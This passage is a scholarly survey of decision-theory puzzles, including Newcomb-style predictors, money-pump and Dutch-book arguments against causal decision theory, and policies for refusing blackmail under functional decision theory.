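In Borchert and Spencer, in *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Spencer and a co-author give a counterexample to this theory as well as to Gallow's. They begin with a version of Newcomb's problem in which an agent can take an envelope for nothing or pay $20 for it. It holds $40, plus another $40 if a predictor expected her to pay. Paying can't put money in the envelope, so a two-boxer takes it for nothing. They then add two boxes like the Frustrater's, holding $200 between them instead of $100. If the predictors expected her to pay, there is an extra $40 in each box as well as in the envelope. With perfect predictors, her payoffs are:

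| | Expected A | Expected B | Expected the free envelope | Expected her to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $200 | $100 | $140 |
| Take B | $200 | $0 | $100 | $140 |
| Take the envelope free | $40 | $40 | $40 | $80 |
| Pay $20 for it | $20 | $20 | $20 | $60 |

Borchert and Spencer argue that if it is rational to two-box and to take the envelope in the Frustrater, it should also be rational to take the envelope without paying here. Paying wastes $20 whatever the predictors did, and whichever box she takes will be empty.

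Neither theory recommends taking the free envelope. Under EDT, each box is worth $0, the free envelope $40 and paying $60, so a follower of EDT pays. Under CDT, one of the boxes is always worth at least $60 more than the free envelope.

A weighted average of the two theories, with weight w on EDT and 1 − w on CDT, doesn't recommend the free envelope either. Paying beats the free envelope by $20 under EDT and loses to it by $20 under CDT, so paying has the higher average if w is more than 0.5. The better box loses to the free envelope by $40 under EDT but beats it by at least $60 under CDT, so the box has the higher average if w is less than 0.6. Every weight meets at least one of these conditions, so the free envelope never has the highest average, even though it is the compromise that averaging was meant to produce.

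Gallow's theory recommends taking a box. If the agent takes a box, that box is $40 worse than the free envelope, but if she takes the envelope, it is $60 worse than either box.

On Spencer's theory, she should pay. States that settle what is in the envelope also settle too much about the boxes for any option to pass the test, so she has to use states from before both predictions, when paying looks best. Borchert and Spencer then change the case so that one predictor fills the envelope and another fills the boxes, with every payoff the same. She can now use states that settle the contents of the envelope but not those of the boxes, and on the theory she should take the envelope without paying. It is hard to see why having two predictors instead of one should be worth $20 to her.

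### More money in the boxes, more options on the menu

Gallow's theory goes wrong in the Newcomb Frustrater because of the larger sum in the boxes. Suppose the ordinary Frustrater divides $200 instead of $100 and is never wrong. The agent still gets $40 from the envelope and nothing from a box. But someone who takes the envelope now passes up $100 in each box instead of $50, so Gallow's theory recommends a box. The recommendation switches from the envelope to a box at a total of $160.

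This has some merit. A person taking the envelope is certain that either box would have given her $60 more, and a causal decision theorist can't call that irrelevant. But she could get the extra $60 only by taking a box when the Frustrater expected her not to, and it is never wrong about her. If she should take the envelope when the boxes hold $100, it seems she should also take it when they hold $200.

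With a fallible predictor, the sum should matter, because a mistake in her favour wins her more when the sum is larger. Under EDT a box is worth $200 × (1 − a), where a is the predictor's accuracy. At 90% accuracy a box is worth $20, so she should still take the envelope. At 80% it is worth $40 and she is indifferent, and below that she should take a box.

Another of Gallow's examples shows that adding an option can also change whether a follower of CDT should refuse. The Frustrater is 80% accurate and puts $40 in each box if it expects her to take the envelope. She always begins by thinking that she is equally likely to choose each of her options. If she can choose only between A and the envelope, A is worth $28 to her and she takes the envelope. She does the same if she can choose only between B and the envelope. But if all three options are available, each box is worth about $47 and she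 takes one of them.

This is less perverse than it sounds, because the Frustrater puts $100 in A when it expects her to take B. Once she might take B, she has more reason to think there is money in A.

Under CDT, adding a duplicate of an option can change the choice, though it should make no difference. Gallow imagines a fairy godmother who leaves a cake in whichever city she expects a traveller to visit. She is right 90% of the time about people who go to Damascus and 60% of the time about people who go to Aleppo. A follower of CDT who begins evenly divided between the cities goes to Damascus. If five equally good roads lead to Aleppo and one leads to Damascus, and he begins evenly divided between the six roads, he goes to Aleppo. Gallow's own theory recommends Damascus in both cases.

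Spencer argues that a permissible option can become impermissible when other options are removed. Many theories of choice, including Gerasimou's rule for people who defer, assume that this cannot happen. In the Semi-Frustrater, suppose it is permissible to press the white button with the left hand. If the black button is removed, the agent can choose only which hand to use on the white button. Using the right hand pays $5 more whatever the predictor did, so the agent is back in Newcomb's problem, and a two-boxer must use her right hand.

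Anyone who accepts both verdicts therefore can't rank options the way we rank people by height, since removing a third person from a room never changes which of the other two is taller. EDT does rank options this way. Its followers use the left hand on both menus, but they also take one box in Newcomb's problem.

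## Paying in advance to avoid a choice

An agent who takes an empty box from the Frustrater misses out on $40 but loses none of her own money. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) wanted a case in which a causal decision theorist hands over money she could have kept. She can dismiss her poor results in Newcomb's problem, partly because nobody is likely to offer her the boxes. If other people could profit from her, they would have a reason to seek her out.

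In the Adversarial Offer, a buyer may buy one of two boxes for $1 or walk away at no cost. The seller has put $3 in each box he predicted she wouldn't buy. The buyer and seller both think his prediction is 75% likely to be right, and she can't randomise her choice in a way he couldn't foresee.

Let p, q and r be her credences that he predicted she would buy box 1, box 2 and neither.

- Box 1 holds $3 with probability q + r
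- Box 2 holds $3 with probability p + r

Since p, q and r add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + r, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. Under CDT, the box with that probability is worth at least 1/2 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so a follower of CDT buys it.

Under EDT, the buyer considers how likely a box is to hold money if she buys it. It holds $3 only if the seller failed to predict the purchase, which has probability 0.25, so buying is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. If the seller's accuracy is a, buying is worth 3(1 − a) − 1 dollars. This is negative when a is more than two-thirds, so a follower of EDT does not buy above that accuracy.

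The follower of CDT agrees with the seller as soon as she has paid. Her purchase is evidence about what he predicted, so she now thinks her box is 75% likely to be empty and values it at only $0.75.

### The Monday opt-out

A causal decision theorist can reply that $0.25 is only an expected loss, and that the two sides disagree about how to calculate expectations. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore looked for a certain loss. The seller might let the buyer cancel her purchase for a fee of, say, $0.20. She would accept, since she has just paid $1 for something she values at $0.75. But if she knew about this offer beforehand, she would foresee that she would buy a box, cancel and lose $0.20, so she wouldn't buy one.

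They put the extra choice first instead. The seller made his prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, he says that he will drop the offer if the buyer pays him $0.20. He hasn't tried to predict whether she will accept, and she can't bind herself on Monday to do anything on Tuesday. If she knows that she will follow CDT on Tuesday, she can reason as follows:

- If she doesn't pay, she will buy a box tomorrow, because one of them will look worth at least $0.50.
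- She may not know which box it will be, but the seller has probably foreseen it, so it has only a 25% chance of holding $3.
- Tomorrow's purchase isn't one of today's options. She has to predict it, as she would predict another person's behaviour, and she expects it to lose her $0.25.
- Paying now loses her $0.20, which is better.

So she pays, although she could have refused both offers and lost nothing. CDT matters only for predicting what she will do on Tuesday. Someone who followed EDT on Monday but knew she would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay.

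A Dutch book is a set of transactions that guarantees a loss, though the agent accepts each one. Some of the best-known arguments for maximising expected utility rely on Dutch books, and Oesterheld and Conitzer think it would be odd to accept such arguments for that conclusion but reject them when they lead further. Traditionally, the bookmaker must not know more than the customer. The seller can meet this condition if somebody else makes the prediction and fills the boxes, and the seller never looks inside.

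It isn't always a fault to want one thing on Monday and another on Tuesday. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT would pay to commit herself to taking one box if the predictor hadn't yet examined her, but afterwards she takes both. This is easy to justify, because the commitment could affect what was in the box and the later choice can't. Followers of EDT change in a similar way when both boxes are transparent, because seeing the money removes the evidence that their choice would have provided. Neither reason applies between Monday and Tuesday. The boxes are already full or empty on Monday, and the buyer gets no new evidence overnight about what is in them. The only change is that she can now buy a box.

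### A seller who punishes coin-tossing

If the buyer chose a box by tossing a coin whose result the seller couldn't predict, she would find $3 at least half the time and make an average profit of at least $0.50. But CDT never requires her to toss a coin, because the expected value of tossing is the average of the two boxes' expected values, which can't exceed the higher one. A buyer who breaks ties by taking the first box alphabetically also follows CDT, and a seller could easily learn her habit.

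Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider buyers who toss a coin when the boxes tie. The seller could leave both boxes empty whenever he predicts a coin toss, much as Nozick's predictor leaves the opaque box empty, but this may put the buyer off altogether. If her credence that he predicted a toss is t, she can be sure only that her expected gain from buying the better box is at least 0.5 − 1.5t dollars. This bound is negative when t is more than 1/3, so she may then think neither box is worth buying.

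It works better if the seller watches her. He fills the boxes as usual, but takes the money out if he sees her toss a coin. If he is sure to notice, tossing the coin causes her to buy an empty box and lose $1. Under CDT she therefore doesn't toss it, which leaves her with the original options, and she buys a box.

He doesn't have to be good at spotting coin tosses, because any chance that he notices one makes tossing worth less than the average of the two boxes, and so less than the better box. If he notices 10% of the time, buyers who toss a coin make 0.9 × $1.50 − $1 = $0.35 on average, while those who follow CDT and buy the better-looking box still lose $0.25.

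### Two rooms and a free $1,000

Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* adds an earlier choice to the Frustrater. An agent must enter either Room 1, where she gets $35, or Room 2, where she faces the Frustrater with $40 in the envelope and $100 in the boxes. A follower of CDT knows that she would take a box in Room 2. If the Frustrater is 90% accurate, she expects about $10 from that box, so she enters Room 1.

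Spencer argues that no rational agent would prefer Room 1. In his terms, a decision guarantees a sum if the agent knows of a particular option that would yield it, and forces a sum if she knows that every option would yield it. He assumes that she cares only about money and values each dollar equally. His Guaranteed Principle states that a rational agent strictly prefers a decision that guarantees a larger sum to one that forces a smaller sum. Room 2 guarantees $40 and Room 1 forces $35.

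We can see why the principle is attractive by imagining a third room that contains only the envelope. This room is better than Room 1 by $5. Adding the two boxes shouldn't make it worse for a rational agent, since she doesn't have to take either of them. The boxes also can't hurt her by changing the prediction, because the Frustrater made it yesterday.

The principle isn't meant for people who expect to choose badly. If a brain lesion made someone pick the worst option on any large menu, she would be wise to choose a room with nothing to pick from. Spencer thinks a follower of CDT is in a similar position. She is right to stay out of Room 2, given what she would do there. Her mistake is being disposed to take a box, and a perfectly rational agent never needs protection from her own dispositions.

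In *Frustration and Delay*, the agent turns down money instead of paying it. She can have $1,000 if she waits five minutes before choosing between two boxes, one of which holds $1,000,000. Under CDT she refuses, because taking one of the boxes now looks better. Ahmed finds this ironic, because two-boxers argue that the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem is also free and that leaving it would be foolish.

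The arguments have different premises:

| | What a follower of CDT does | What she has to believe about her later choice | Why this seems irrational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday opt-out | Pays $0.20 | She will follow CDT and buy a box | She could have refused both offers and lost nothing |
| Two rooms | Takes $35 | She will follow CDT and take a box | It violates the Guaranteed Principle |
| Frustration and Delay | Turns down $1,000 | The scan has probably foreseen which box she will take | Accepting would only have made her $1,000 richer |

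Ahmed's case doesn't depend on the agent's knowing what theory she will follow in five minutes. The buyer on Monday and the agent outside the two rooms act sensibly if they are right about what they will do next, so any mistake must lie in the later choice. But in *Frustration and Delay* the first choice looks wrong whatever theory the agent follows in the second.

### Whether the seller could predict well enough

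The seller doesn't need to be very reliable for these schemes to work, which weakens the objection that nobody could predict a causal decision theorist well enough. A follower of CDT always buys one of the two boxes, so the seller would be right half the time by guessing. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that he can profit from any improvement on that by changing the prize. If he is right 55% of the time, for example, he can put $2.10 in the box he expects the buyer to leave. Under CDT, her expected gain from buying the box she thinks more likely to contain the money is then at least 5 cents, but she loses 5.5 cents on average.

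Most people are at least this predictable. They follow patterns even in rock-paper-scissors, where being unpredictable is an advantage. By October 2020, one online program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost.

One could argue that a person with such habits isn't following CDT, because following CDT requires her to out-think the seller or choose randomly enough. On that view, a deterministic computer program whose code the seller had read could never follow CDT, however carefully it calculated expected utilities. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this unsatisfactory and want a decision theory that gives good advice to predictable agents too.

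### Staying undecided

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz denies that CDT tells the buyer to buy a box. The argument that it does uses her credences from before she deliberates. On Schwarz's preferred version of CDT, an option must still have the highest expected utility at the moment she chooses it. Buying either box fails this test, because once she has settled on one, the other looks better. Walking away fails too, because once she has settled on that, she thinks both boxes are probably full and she could get $3 for $1.

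Schwarz concludes that she should remain undecided. She will still end up doing something, as people do when they just pick, but she won't have decided to do it. Her profit depends on what the seller can foresee. If he can foresee only that she will be undecided between the boxes, he has to guess which one she will end up with, and she makes an average profit of at least $0.50. She then has no reason to pay $0.20 on Monday, and she does better than a follower of EDT, who makes nothing.

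If the seller can also foresee how her indecision will end, even slightly better than chance, she has no stable state. Suppose she is evenly undecided between the boxes, and he can guess correctly 55% of the time which one she will end up with. Staying undecided is then worth 0.45 × $3 − $1 = $0.35, but each box on its own still looks worth $0.50, so she has a reason to pick one.

Schwarz suggests that walking away may be the best of the unstable options in this version, as it intuitively seems to be. The agent would then have nothing to fear on Tuesday and no reason to pay on Monday. Another possibility he suggests is that none of her options on Tuesday is rationally permitted or forbidden. In that case she might sensibly pay $0.20 if she suspects that she will buy a box, but CDT wouldn't have recommended buying one.

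The second suggestion could also apply to *Frustration and Delay*, where the scan predicts which box the agent ends up with. With a 99% accurate scan, being undecided between taking A now and taking B now is worth $10,000, which is less than the $11,000 she expects if she accepts the money and waits. Neither state is stable, because at least one box always looks worth $500,000 or more. So CDT might give no recommendation here, instead of recommending that she refuse. This is an uncomfortable result, because the only question is whether to accept a free $1,000.

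### Paying $60 to swap

Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, describes a case that gives Schwarz more trouble. In Utility Cycle, an agent takes one of three boxes, and what they hold depends on which one a predictor expected her to take:

| | In A | In B | In C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected A | $0 | $100 | bill for $100 |
| Expected B | bill for $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Expected C | $100 | bill for $100 | $0 |

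The predictor is right 80% of the time, and makes each of the two possible mistakes 10% of the time. The agent tells an assistant which box she wants. The assistant then offers, for $60, to bring her the next box instead, meaning B if she asked for A, C if she asked for B, and A if she asked for C. The prediction is about the box she ends up with, and she knows all this from the start.

Suppose she has asked for A. Box B holds $100 more than A if the predictor expected her to end up with A or B, and $200 less if it expected C. She can no longer end up with C, so she is 90% sure that the predictor expected A or B, whether or not she swaps. Under CDT, swapping therefore gains her 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $200 = $70, so she pays the $60. She would do the same if she had asked for B or C. But whichever box she ends up with is worth $0 on average, so she loses an average of $60. She could have had the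 same box for nothing by asking for it at the start and refusing to swap. A follower of EDT values both boxes at $0 and keeps her money.

The swap is a stable choice, so Schwarz can't say that the agent should be undecided about it. He looks at the first choice instead, and assumes an infallible predictor. If she knows that she will pay to swap, her final payoffs are:

| | Expected to ask for A | Expected to ask for B | Expected to ask for C |
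|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for A, swap for B | −$60 | −$160 | $40 |
| Ask for B, swap for C | $40 | −$60 | −$160 |
| Ask for C, swap for A | −$160 | $40 | −$60 |

Schwarz finds no stable state at this stage, but his table contains an error. He deducts the fee from the contents of the box the agent first asks for, when he should deduct it from the contents of the box she receives. With the correct figures, an agent who is evenly undecided between the boxes values each at −$60 and also expects −$60 if she stays undecided, so she has no reason to change. On Schwarz's version of CDT, she can therefore be rationally undecided at first, rationally pay to swap, and be certain to lose $60. Schwarz can't reply here, as he could in the Adversarial Offer, that CDT never permitted the purchase.

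If the predictor couldn't foresee how her indecision would end, all three predictions would still be equally likely after she had asked for A. Box B would then be worth no more than A on average, so she wouldn't pay $60 for it. Here too, Schwarz's reply works only against such a predictor.

Gallow accepts that followers of CDT will lose the $60. An agent who can't bind her future self is like a series of separate people, and a group of people may each act rationally and still ruin themselves, as fishermen do when each takes too many fish. Gallow calls the loss "an intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". Schwarz objects that this kind of tragedy needs people with different interests, whereas the agent wants to end up with as much money as possible at both stages.

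His own explanation is that the set-up is biased against followers of CDT, as he thinks Newcomb's problem is. If the predictor expects someone to ask for A and then swap, it puts a bill in A. If it expects her to keep A, it leaves A empty. But in every case, one of the three boxes holds $100, another holds a bill for $100 and the third is empty. Gallow points out that someone who never paid to swap would do better in the same surroundings, so the agent can't blame her losses on having had less money in front of her.

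### Choosing a whole plan

A follower of CDT might avoid paying on Monday if she evaluated whole plans instead of single acts. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a version of CDT in which she does on Tuesday whatever she would have committed to on Monday. Her four plans are to pay the $0.20, buy box 1, buy box 2 or buy nothing. Buying nothing is better than paying the $0.20, whatever the seller predicted, so she doesn't pay.

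She doesn't refuse the boxes either, because one of them still looks worth at least $0.50. She plans to buy it and loses $0.25 on average, five cents more than she would have paid the seller to go away. The same thing happens with the two rooms. If "enter Room 2 and take A" and "enter Room 2 and take B" are both options, one of them is worth at least $50 under CDT, which is more than the $35 in Room 1. She goes into Room 2, as the Guaranteed Principle requires, and probably finds an empty box. Spencer notes that allowing these long-range options would remove the conflict with his principle, but he denies that they exist, since at the door she can decide only which room to enter.

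*A plan-based causal decision theory* (Rothfus 2022) develops a version of CDT that values present and future acts in the same way. This version satisfies the Guaranteed Principle in Spencer's case, but Rothfus shows that valuing acts this way isn't enough to satisfy the principle in general. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (Rothfus 2024) argues that, on the assumptions about belief used to charge CDT and EDT with inconsistency over time, any theory that meets a pair of attractive conditions is also inconsistent over time.

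If agents follow plans, their choices can also depend on when planning begins. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she follows the plan that CDT would have favoured before her first decision, she takes one box, because on Thursday a commitment could still have affected the scan. Without the peppermint, her first decision comes after the scan, so she takes both boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer also imagine that the buyer's wife makes the Monday decision from their joint account. The couple still lose $0.20, but it is unclear whether the husband on Tuesday should follow a plan that his wife would have made for him.

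Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss another modification, which uses imprecise credences. The rule that favoured the Frustrater's envelope, which compares each option's lowest CDT value across several credences, also leads the buyer to refuse both boxes. If exactly one box is full, a bet on one is a bet against the other, so a buyer who refuses both has to give up the idea that a rational person always accepts at least one of two complementary bets.

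### Sure losses and single choices

Ahmed, in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, argues that CDT must be wrong because it can lead to a guaranteed loss over a series of choices. Spencer also rejects CDT, but he thinks this argument fails because two rational choices can add up to a sure loss. He adapts an example of Ahmed's in which an agent takes either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one containing $10. The opaque box holds $50 if a predictor expected her to take it alone, and a $50 debt if it expected her to take both. Before she looks inside, she must bet on whether the predictor was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

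| | Expected one box | Expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet it was right | $75 | −$125 |
| Take one, bet it was wrong | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet it was right | −$15 | −$15 |
| Take both, bet it was wrong | $135 | −$65 |

The predictor is 90% accurate, so she will bet that it was right whatever she takes. Suppose she initially thinks the two predictions are equally likely. Under CDT, taking one box is then worth 0.5 × $75 − 0.5 × $125 = −$25, and taking both is worth −$15. She takes both and is certain to lose $15, although she could have had a certain $25 from the second row.

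Spencer sees this as a prisoner's dilemma between the agent when she takes the boxes and the agent when she bets. Her choice of boxes is evidence of what the predictor expected, so she values the same plan differently before and after choosing. She values the plan in the top row at −$25 at first and at $55 once she has taken one box. Schwarz's blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* defends CDT in a similar case by arguing that an agent controls only what she does now. Two prisoners who betray each other would both have done better by keeping quiet, but neither could have brought that about alone.

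This defence works less well for the two rooms. Suppose the agent thinks the two boxes are equally likely to hold the $100. Both at the door and once inside, she values taking a box at $50, taking the envelope at $40 and taking Room 1 at $35. So at both stages she prefers every option in Room 2 to Room 1, yet she chooses Room 1. Similarly, in the opt-out case, she would rank buying a box above buying nothing, and buying nothing above paying $0.20, on both days, yet she pays the $0.20.

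Followers of EDT can also lose money by paying in advance. Gallow gives an example, drawing on the work of Ian Wells, in which a contestant takes box L or box M on behalf of an orphan called Oliver. If a 90% accurate predictor expected her to take L, there is $100 in L and $110 in M. If it expected her to take M, there is nothing in L and $10 in M. Under EDT, L is worth $90 and M is worth $20. Oliver has seen inside the boxes and wants to tell her what they hold. If she lets him, she will take M, since it holds $10 more than L whatever he says. She would therefore let the organisers take $60 from Oliver to keep him quiet, because she could then take L, which is worth $30 after the payment, instead of M, which is worth $20. Whatever the boxes hold, he ends up $70 worse off than if she had listened.

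An evidential decision theorist can say that something important happens between the contestant's two choices, because hearing from Oliver would destroy the evidence that taking L provides. Nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday. The difference is real, but it doesn't help Oliver, and it suggests that an avoidable payment isn't enough to refute a theory.

A sure loss shows that something has gone wrong only if at least one of the choices behind it was irrational. In the opt-out case, anyone who expects to buy a box on Tuesday and can't stop herself should make the payment. The irrational choice would therefore have to be the purchase, which is already part of the Adversarial Offer without any Monday payment. The opt-out does remove one defence of the purchase. On Tuesday, a follower of CDT can dismiss the expected loss of $0.25 as an evidential decision theorist's calculation,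 but on Monday she calculates the same loss herself and pays $0.20 to avoid it.

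## Refusing threats as a policy

In the opt-out case, the buyer pays $0.20 on Monday because she can't commit then to what she will do on Tuesday. Someone who can commit in advance to how she will respond to threats may gain a good deal. Some threateners choose their victims by predicting who will pay, and they have no reason to approach someone they expect to refuse.

Suppose a blackmailer threatens everyone he expects to pay and nobody else. His predictive accuracy is a, both for people who would pay and for people who would refuse. He demands d, always inflicts a harm of h on people who refuse, and never harms people who pay. Before he has made any threats, the two policies have these expected losses:

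- Always pay: a × d
- Always refuse: (1 − a) × h

A payer loses d whenever he predicts her response correctly. A refuser loses h only when he mistakes her for a payer. Refusing is therefore the better policy when

a > h/(h + d)

If the demand is $1,000 and the harm is $100,000, the threshold is 100,000/101,000, or about 0.990.

| Blackmailer's accuracy | Always pay | Always refuse | Better policy |
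|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | −$999 | −$100 | Refuse |
| 99.5% | −$995 | −$500 | Refuse |
| 99% | −$990 | −$1,000 | Pay, just |
| 95% | −$950 | −$5,000 | Pay |

The moviegoer has the same threshold, because her windshield also costs a hundred times the demand. This threshold is much harder to meet than the one for taking one box in Newcomb's problem, where EDT requires an accuracy of only 50.05%. A one-boxer misses out on $1,000 if the predictor is wrong about her, while a refuser loses $100,000 if the blackmailer is wrong about her.

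The threshold is lower if the blackmailer sometimes bluffs. If he punishes only half the people who refuse, it falls to 50,000/51,000, or about 98%.

A single accuracy figure can also mislead, because refusers are hurt only when the blackmailer mistakes them for payers. Refusing is the better policy whenever refusers receive threats less than d/h times as often as payers do, and d/h is again the critical risk. Suppose a cautious blackmailer threatens half of all payers and one refuser in a thousand. Payers then lose $500 on average and refusers lose $100, although he fails to threaten half of the people who would have paid.

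If carrying out a threat would also hurt the blackmailer, she has good reason to threaten only people who are very likely to give in. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call Mechanical Blackmail, a blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it came out. She can start a computer program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. If she cares only about money, she should start it only if she is more than about 99.9% sure that the victim will pay.

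Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that she always threatens payers and wrongly threatens 0.09% of refusers. Payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose an average of $900, so refusing is better. If she wrongly threatened 0.11% of refusers, they would lose $1,100 on average and paying would be better. (The paper has 0.011%, which must be a slip, since refusers would then lose only $110.)

### Threat-ignorers and constrained maximisers

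The idea that a person can protect herself by being unable to give in is older than FDT, and Thomas Schelling did much to develop it. The philosopher Derek Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) describes what Parfit calls Schelling's Case. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless he unlocks his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber can see that threatening him is now pointless. He also has less reason to kill anyone, because a madman can't call the police.

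A settled disposition could have the same effect as such a drug if other people could see it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) considers "transparent" people, who can't deceive each other about their dispositions. He calls a conditional announcement a threat if carrying it out would be worse for both sides, and a warning if it would be worse only for the person receiving it. A threat-fulfiller always carries out his threats, and a threat-ignorer always ignores other people's, even when he knows this will be worse for him.

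Parfit imagines two transparent people on a desert island. One has a bomb that would kill them both, and he makes the other his slave by turning himself into a threat-fulfiller. The slave can free himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, because the bomb's owner will see the change and won't make a threat that he would have to carry out by killing himself too. Parfit thinks that transparent people would probably do best as threat-ignorers who also keep their promises. But he denies that this makes it rational to ignore a threat that has actually been made, and this is the main objection to the policy.

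The philosopher David Gauthier thought that acts can be rational because they follow from a disposition worth having. His best-known example is the constrained maximiser, who cooperates with similarly disposed people even when she could gain by cheating them. As MacIntosh summarises the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, this disposition gives her the highest utility she can in practice get from dealing with such people, so it is rational for her to acquire it and then to act on it.

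In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier describes a farmer whose crops ripen a week before his neighbour's. Each would do better if they harvested both farms together. But the farmer is about to retire to Florida, and once his neighbour has helped him, he will gain nothing by helping in return. If he decides each act by its own consequences, he can't sincerely promise to help, and the neighbour, who is a good judge of sincerity, won't help him. Gauthier concludes that we should judge a way of deliberating by all its effects, including the choices it makes possible. A farmer who honours such promises gets help with his harvest and is better off even after returning it.

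Gauthier found threats harder to accommodate than promises. Suppose two neighbours share the upkeep of a lane, and one plans to stop contributing because he knows the other needs the lane and will maintain it anyway. She threatens to let it fall into disrepair if he does. She has to carry out the threat only if it fails, and doing so leaves her worse off than if she had never made it. The farmer who keeps his promise, by contrast, is better off than if he had never made one. Gauthier therefore withdrew his earlier defence of carrying out failed threats, which he had used to support nuclear deterrence.

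Gauthier then partly restored it for policies. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. Some acts of retaliation will lose it money, but Gauthier thinks they are rational as long as the policy as a whole has left the firm better off. This test would support a victim who refuses a mistaken $1,000 demand, even at a cost of $100,000, if a policy of refusing has already spared the victim a hundred such demands. It gives much less support if the blackmailer misjudges the victim the first time.

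### How FDT builds the policy into the choice

Parfit's slave has to change his disposition before the next threat comes. Followers of CDT and EDT are in a similar position in Mechanical Blackmail. They would pay to bind themselves to refuse, but if they haven't bound themselves by the time the threat arrives, they send the $1,000. A follower of FDT refuses without preparing in advance, because she chooses as if her decision also determined what the blackmailer predicted.

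Yudkowsky and Soares explain this with two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other also shows 7336, although neither affects the other. Both displays depend on the same mathematical function, a relation Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, that is only a correlation, because one would still be pink if the other's owner had bought a green one instead. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies a calculator's display would have written something else if the display had been different.

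On this view, a good predictor is like the second calculator. It works out what the agent's decision procedure will produce, so its prediction and her act both depend on that procedure. Levinstein and Soares give the formula, where S is a state and P is the agent's probability:

FDT value of A = Σ P(S | do(procedure outputs A)) × U(A & S)

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It means setting one variable to a chosen value and updating only what depends on it. CDT can use the same formula with the agent's physical act as the variable. FDT uses the output of the agent's decision procedure, so the prediction changes along with the act.

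In Mechanical Blackmail, with an error rate of 0.09%, a woman who follows FDT and has received the threat reasons as follows:

1. What I do depends on what my procedure outputs when it receives a threat. So does the blackmailer's prediction, and therefore whether I receive a threat at all.
2. If the output is "pay", she foresees it and threatens me, and I lose $1,000.
3. If the output is "refuse", she threatens me only by mistake. I lose $1,000,000 with a probability of 0.0009, or $900 on average.
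4. The output should therefore be "refuse".

The third step is strange because the FDT agent already has the threat in front of her. Followers of CDT and EDT take the threat's arrival as settled and compare a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000. The FDT agent uses the threat only to identify which of her decision procedure's outputs she is now choosing, and she still averages over the cases in which no threat would have come. In the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent chooses a policy that specifies an act for every observation she might make.

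The second step has a further difficulty. If her procedure in fact outputs "refuse", it does so as a matter of logic, so supposing that it outputs "pay" is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. Levinstein and Soares admit that nobody yet has a full theory of such suppositions, or of how similar two procedures must be before one counts as a model of the other, but they think the answers are clear enough in their own examples. The answers may be less clear with an actual blackmailer, who may have chosen his victim partly by judging her character and partly because she drives an expensive car. If he chose her only because of the car, her decision procedure had no bearing on his choice, and a follower of FDT should pay him whenever a follower of CDT would.

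### XOR Blackmail

FDT and EDT both recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem and buying the coin in Damascus. Levinstein and Soares use a case called XOR Blackmail to separate them. ("XOR" is a logician's term for "one or the other but not both".)

A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An accurate predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter from him. In the letter, he explains that he has sent it if and only if exactly one of these is true:

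- She has no termites, and she will pay him $1,000 when she gets the letter.
- She has termites, and she won't pay him.

She receives the letter and believes it. If the predictor never makes mistakes, there are four possibilities:

| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She is someone who would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| She is someone who would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

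Under EDT, she considers only the two cells that contain a letter. If she pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000, whereas if she refuses, she has them and loses $1,000,000, so she pays.

Under CDT, her credence that she has termites, t, is the same whatever she does:

- Pay: −$1,001,000 × t − $1,000 × (1 − t) = −$1,000,000t − $1,000
- Refuse: −$1,000,000t

Refusing is better by $1,000. The word "blackmail" is misleading because the predictor isn't threatening to do anything. The house either had termites or didn't before he wrote. Refusing his demand doesn't raise the probability of termites, so the earlier rule for yielding to threats gives her no reason to pay.

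FDT also recommends refusing, but its followers differ from CDT's about what would have happened if they had paid. Suppose a woman has refused and does have termites. If she follows CDT, she thinks that she would still have had the letter and the termites, and the infallible predictor would have been wrong, whereas if she follows FDT, she thinks the predictor would never have sent the letter. She would have had termites in either case, so paying gains her nothing. Levinstein and Soares reach the same two totals for FDT as for CDT, with t as the probability of termites before any letter came. They subtract $1,000 for payers even when no letter arrives, but correcting this doesn't change the recommendation.

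Suppose 1% of houses have termites. On average, people who would pay lose 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990, and people who would refuse lose $10,000. People who pay this predictor therefore can't defend their choice as one-boxers do, by pointing out that they end up richer than people who choose differently. Even a follower of EDT would commit to refusing if she could do so before any letter arrived, because at that point being a payer is not evidence about termites.

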